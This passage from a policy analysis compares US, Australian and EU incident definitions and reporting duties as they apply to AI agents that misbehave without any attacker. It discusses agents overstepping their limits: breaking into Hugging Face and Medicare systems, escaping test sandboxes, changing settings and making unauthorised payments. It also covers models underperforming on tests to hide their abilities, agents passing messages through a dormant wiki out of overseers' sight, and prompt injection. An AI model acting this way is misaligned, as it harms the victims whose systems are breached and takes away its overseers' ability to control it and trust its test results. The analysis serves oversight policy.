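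Bad advice falls outside an agency's remit under every rule except possibly the control rule, which could cover it if the operator had forbidden the subject, for example by telling a shopping assistant not to discuss medicines.

The control rule covers the payment and the hidden abilities, which the damage rule misses, but it does not cover the stolen data, which the damage rule does. An agency that replaced its existing remit with the control rule would no longer cover prompt injection, which respondents to CAISI ranked as the most serious threat. Together, the two rules cover four of the five harms. The US agencies have in effect combined them by defining control incidents alongside cybersecurity incidents.

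Even that combination can miss cases the attacker rule includes. If a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon, no information system is harmed and the model has followed a user's instructions, but NIST's taxonomy lists the trick as an attack.

### "Without lawful authority" in US law

In 2014, Congress defined an "incident" in federal information security law, at 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(2). An event qualifies if it meets either of two tests. The first covers events that endanger, or are about to endanger, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system "without lawful authority". The second covers actual or imminent violations of the law, or of an organisation's security rules or acceptable use policies.

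Neither part requires an attacker. An "occurrence" can be a flood or a typing error as well as a break-in, so the first part is the damage rule with one more condition.

The condition "without lawful authority" sensibly excludes acts that would otherwise arguably be incidents, such as an administrator taking a server offline to repair it or a police officer with a warrant reading private files.

With AI agents, it is hard to decide whose authority counts, mainly when they act inside the operator's own systems, where the operator can grant permission. The question is easier when an agent breaks into someone else's system. OpenAI had no authority over Hugging Face's servers, so it had none to give its agents, and the break-in meets the first condition.

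For example, the company let the uptime agent change the update settings. On a technical reading, the agent therefore had authority and there was no incident. The objection that Anthropic and Microsoft raised with NIST is based on this reading. On a narrower reading, permission covers only the purpose for which the company gave it, just as a cleaner with a key to the records room may empty the bins but may not destroy the files.

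The narrower reading is closer to how organisations treat their staff. The word "lawful" also supports it slightly, because access settings control what software can do, not what anyone has a right to do. But an agency relying on this reading would have to show what the company's purpose was, and "maximise uptime" doesn't make that clear.

The second limb avoids the problem because it does not contain the words "without lawful authority" or require damage to any of the three properties. Under it, an agent that breaks a security policy has caused an incident even if it had every technical permission it used. This brings the statute quite close to the control rule, but the statute covers only certain kinds of policy, and an investigator would find it much easier to rely on a written policy.

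An organisation can use this to its advantage by choosing which policy a rule goes in. A $5,000 spending limit in a purchasing manual is a financial control, and an agent that exceeds it has probably not caused an incident under the statute. If the company puts the same limit in an acceptable use policy for AI agents, the payment is much more likely to count as one. A laboratory could likewise use such a policy to require its models to make a full effort in every test. A lawyer might object that these policies bind the people who use a system and not the system itself, so the policy should state plainly that it applies to agents.

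Meeting the definition does not give a US security agency power over a private AI developer. The strongest tool in this part of the law is the binding operational directive, a "compulsory direction to an agency" to protect federal information and systems. A directive can address a known or reasonably suspected "information security threat, vulnerability, or risk", whether or not an attacker is involved. CISA, which issues these directives, could order federal agencies to stop AI agents from changing update settings, but could not use a directive to order OpenAI to do so.

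The government can also deploy technology to help an agency find and reduce cyber threats, but only "upon request by an agency", according to the statutory text on GovInfo. The definition can also apply to private companies through government contracts, because a procurement rule, *3004.470-2 Definitions*, repeats both parts of it.

The US government's broadest description of agent misbehaviour is in the October practices, which are voluntary.

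### Incidents in Australia's security manual

ASD's *Information security manual* (2026) is also mainly guidance, describing itself as a framework that an organisation "can use", although other laws may separately require an organisation to report incidents. Earlier editions defined a cyber security incident as an unwanted or unexpected security event that had compromised business operations or probably would. This definition does not require an attacker, and it is potentially wider than the damage rule because a company's operations can suffer even if its data and systems are intact.

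The explanations in the September 2026 edition tend to focus on attackers. The edition describes an incident policy as a way to deal with "malicious activity on networks and hosts", and its passage on insider threats is about people who act maliciously.

The list of incidents to report to ASD is more mixed. Ransomware and denial-of-service attacks need an attacker, but "unauthorised access or attempts to access a system" does not. The Medicare break-in fits that entry whether or not the OpenAI agent had any intentions. The gym assistant's case is less clear because the list has no entry for improper changes to records, so the gym would have to describe the loss of a customer's place on the waiting list as unauthorised access.

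The manual also describes ASD's "limited use obligation", which bars any regulatory use of information that organisations volunteer about an incident. A company that is unsure whether its agent's behaviour counts as an incident can therefore ask ASD without handing evidence to a regulator.

### Attackers and loss of control in EU law

The EU's AI Act is binding, unlike most of the documents in the first table, and its cyber security provision follows the attacker rule. Paragraph 5 on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk AI systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". High-risk systems are those the Act regulates most closely, such as AI that screens job applicants. An agent acting on its operator's instructions is not an unauthorised third party, and the uptime agent did not alter its own performance.

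Paragraph 4 covers "errors, faults or inconsistencies" and applies even without an attacker. It would suit an agent that behaves erratically, but the uptime agent fits neither paragraph neatly, just as it fit none of the types of threat source neatly in NIST's 2012 guide. A lawyer might still argue that paragraph 5 covers it, because the list there ends with "model flaws", although every other item in the list is an attack.

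Article 15 may not matter much for agents anyway. In April, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Act covers agents "mainly" through its rules on general-purpose AI (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). General-purpose AI means models that can do many kinds of task, including large language models.

By contrast, the code of practice for those models requires developers of the most advanced ones to always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. These are weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which does not require an attacker.

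The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also defines "deception" to include cases where a model detects that it is being evaluated and underperforms to hide its abilities. Its "insider threats" include hostile operations by AI models with access to a developer's sensitive resources, as well as those by disgruntled employees and spies.

The drafters evidently knew that security vocabulary could narrow the subject. Their glossary uses "risk modelling" instead of "threat modelling" because the latter "has a specific meaning in cybersecurity". They also kept safety measures and security measures in separate commitments. The security commitment, as summarised on the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, covers unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft of the model. An agent that oversteps its task would mostly come under the safety commitment.

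The EU can treat loss of control and security separately because one body, the Commission's AI Office, enforces the rules for both. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, has a supporting role. Whether loss of control counts as a "security" matter therefore makes less difference in the EU than it would in the United States, where CISA's strongest powers depend on that classification.

### Reporting duties and the German wiki

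The code is voluntary, and signing it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. The duties behind it are law. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55(1)(c), which requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code turns that phrase into deadlines, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

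| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cyber security breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines depend on the harm, not the threat source. A serious data theft has the same deadline whether an attacker hijacked the agent or the agent acted alone. Even bad advice, which no security rule covers, has a deadline if someone dies after following it. An unauthorised payment has one only if the loss is serious enough to count as harm to property.

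OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about a break-in that its own security team had already documented. If the victim had been European and the breach serious, OpenAI would have had five days to tell the AI Office, though that deadline does not cover telling the victim.

Some control incidents have no reporting deadline. For two months, OpenAI agents passed messages to each other through a dormant German-language wiki, making about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm, so none of the deadlines clearly applied. OpenAI did file a report, but the Commission would not disclose when. The incident would probably count as a control incident under the October US definition, because the agents had opened a communication channel that OpenAI had not approved,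 but the US practices would not have required OpenAI to report it either.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems may turn out broader. Hunton, a law firm, notes that the Commission's draft guidance on incidents with such systems lists "unexpected behaviors" as an example of an incident or malfunction. But no one has to report an unexpected behaviour unless it is part of a serious incident.

### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

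The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Later that month, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The topics included safety, security and how the companies train their models.

Euronews made the inquiry into the summer's break-ins public in October, in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In the first round of requests, the Commission asked, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot escape.

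The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It wanted to know, among other things, whether the agents had breached any organisations based in the EU. If it finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

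Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents because they happened during testing. Two exemptions could support this argument. Article 2(6) exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system is on the market or in service.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, reads the scientific exemption narrowly because the word "sole" rules out any model with a second purpose and the Act treats research aimed at products separately. A model that a company also sells could hardly qualify. The model most involved at Hugging Face is a harder case because OpenAI never meant to release it. OpenAI would still have to show that it built the model for science and not to improve its products.

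To separate the two kinds of research, Pistillo borrows from the EU's law on chemicals, which defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a test whose agents reached the public internet does not look very controlled. OpenAI could answer that the European Chemicals Agency's guidance concerns whether measures "are in place" to limit exposure, and that its sandbox was such a measure even though it failed. This answer is weaker for Anthropic, because its test environment had an open internet connection from the start.

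The exemption for testing is the companies' better argument, since it specifically describes testing an unreleased model. The Act withholds that exemption from testing in real-world conditions, but both companies had planned simulated tests and reached real systems by accident.

In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission says that developers must assess and reduce risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model". On this view, a developer that sells a model is still responsible for what the model did in testing. This is persuasive for models that reach the market, but less so for a research model that never will, because its developer may never acquire these duties.

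The other reply is that using a model inside the company can count as putting it on the market. Under Recital 97, an explanatory passage of the Act, a model counts as on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Pistillo argues that internal use can meet this test. The law firm Weil is more cautious, saying that the Act generally excludes models used only internally, unless they are essential to a product or service or affect people's rights. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is out of scope.

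The Commission could act under either reading, but neither makes its case secure. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, attributes the difficulty to the Act's origins as product legislation, which focuses on when a product goes on the market. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that the duty may not cover future incidents.

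This dispute is about when in a model's life the AI Office's remit begins, not about attackers. Loss of control is already within that remit. The distinction between a research model and a product would matter little to a victim, who suffers the same damage from either.

An agency's remit can also depend on what the AI is used for. According to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, the EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an intelligence service's own agent exceeded its instructions, the AI Office might be unable to act, however serious the damage.

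### Too wide a remit or too narrow

The best argument against a wide remit is the number of events it could cover. Anthropic gave 0.01 per cent as the upper limit for Mythos 5.1's rate of unwanted actions, which would still allow up to 100,000 in a billion completions. Most would be trivial, but the control rule requires somebody to decide which are significant, and the October practices set no common threshold.

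Regulators have few people for this work. Before the AI Office's new powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. That is little more than one person for each company that received a request in August. The EU plans to expand its capacity to test models, but *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* gives 2027 as the target for having the expanded capacity running.

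Security agencies are also limited by their expertise. They know how to trace an intruder, but working out why a model cheats on a test requires access to its training and people who understand it. NSA and ASD are also intelligence agencies, and many people would object if they began reviewing what chatbots tell their users. That objection is a good reason to keep bad advice off the list, but a much weaker reason to leave out break-ins, which these agencies already investigate.

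A narrow remit creates a different problem by leaving nobody responsible for some harms. Under the attacker rule, Hugging Face and Services Australia could still get help, since each could report an intrusion before knowing its source. The gap is on the developer's side, because once investigators learn that there was no attacker, an agency limited to attacks has no reason to ask why the agent intruded or whether it will happen again.

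The damage rule closes that gap for break-ins but not for unauthorised payments or for models that hide their abilities. An unauthorised payment might interest a bank or the police, but both are used to looking for a person who stole or made a mistake. A model that hides its abilities may interest nobody outside the laboratory, even though this could be the more dangerous of the two harms. A security agency that uses test results to decide which models need restrictions would be relying on scores that such a model had deliberately lowered.

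Much of the tension eases if receiving reports and investigating them are separate tasks. An agency could accept reports under both the damage and control rules, investigate those in which someone's system was harmed, and pass the rest to a body that tests models or supervises payments. The extra work would mostly be sorting reports. The agency would still need a threshold for "significant", which it could set using the reports it received in the first year.

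This only works if there is a body to pass the reports to. In the EU, the AI Office can take a report about a deceptive model and has legal powers over its developer, at least once the model is on the market. In the United States, NIST's AI centre has the expertise, but the October practices give it no way to make a developer answer. Giving CISA a wider definition would not change that, because its directives would still apply only to federal agencies. Congress would have to create the power to compel an answer, whichever agency received it.

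Reports also depend on someone noticing the incident. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, found the German wiki. Soares adds that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. A company may hesitate to report if the recipient can also fine it. act legal mentions the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this offers less protection than ASD's promise not to let regulators use the information. However, the AI Office may be able to order a developer to fix its model, which ASD cannot do.
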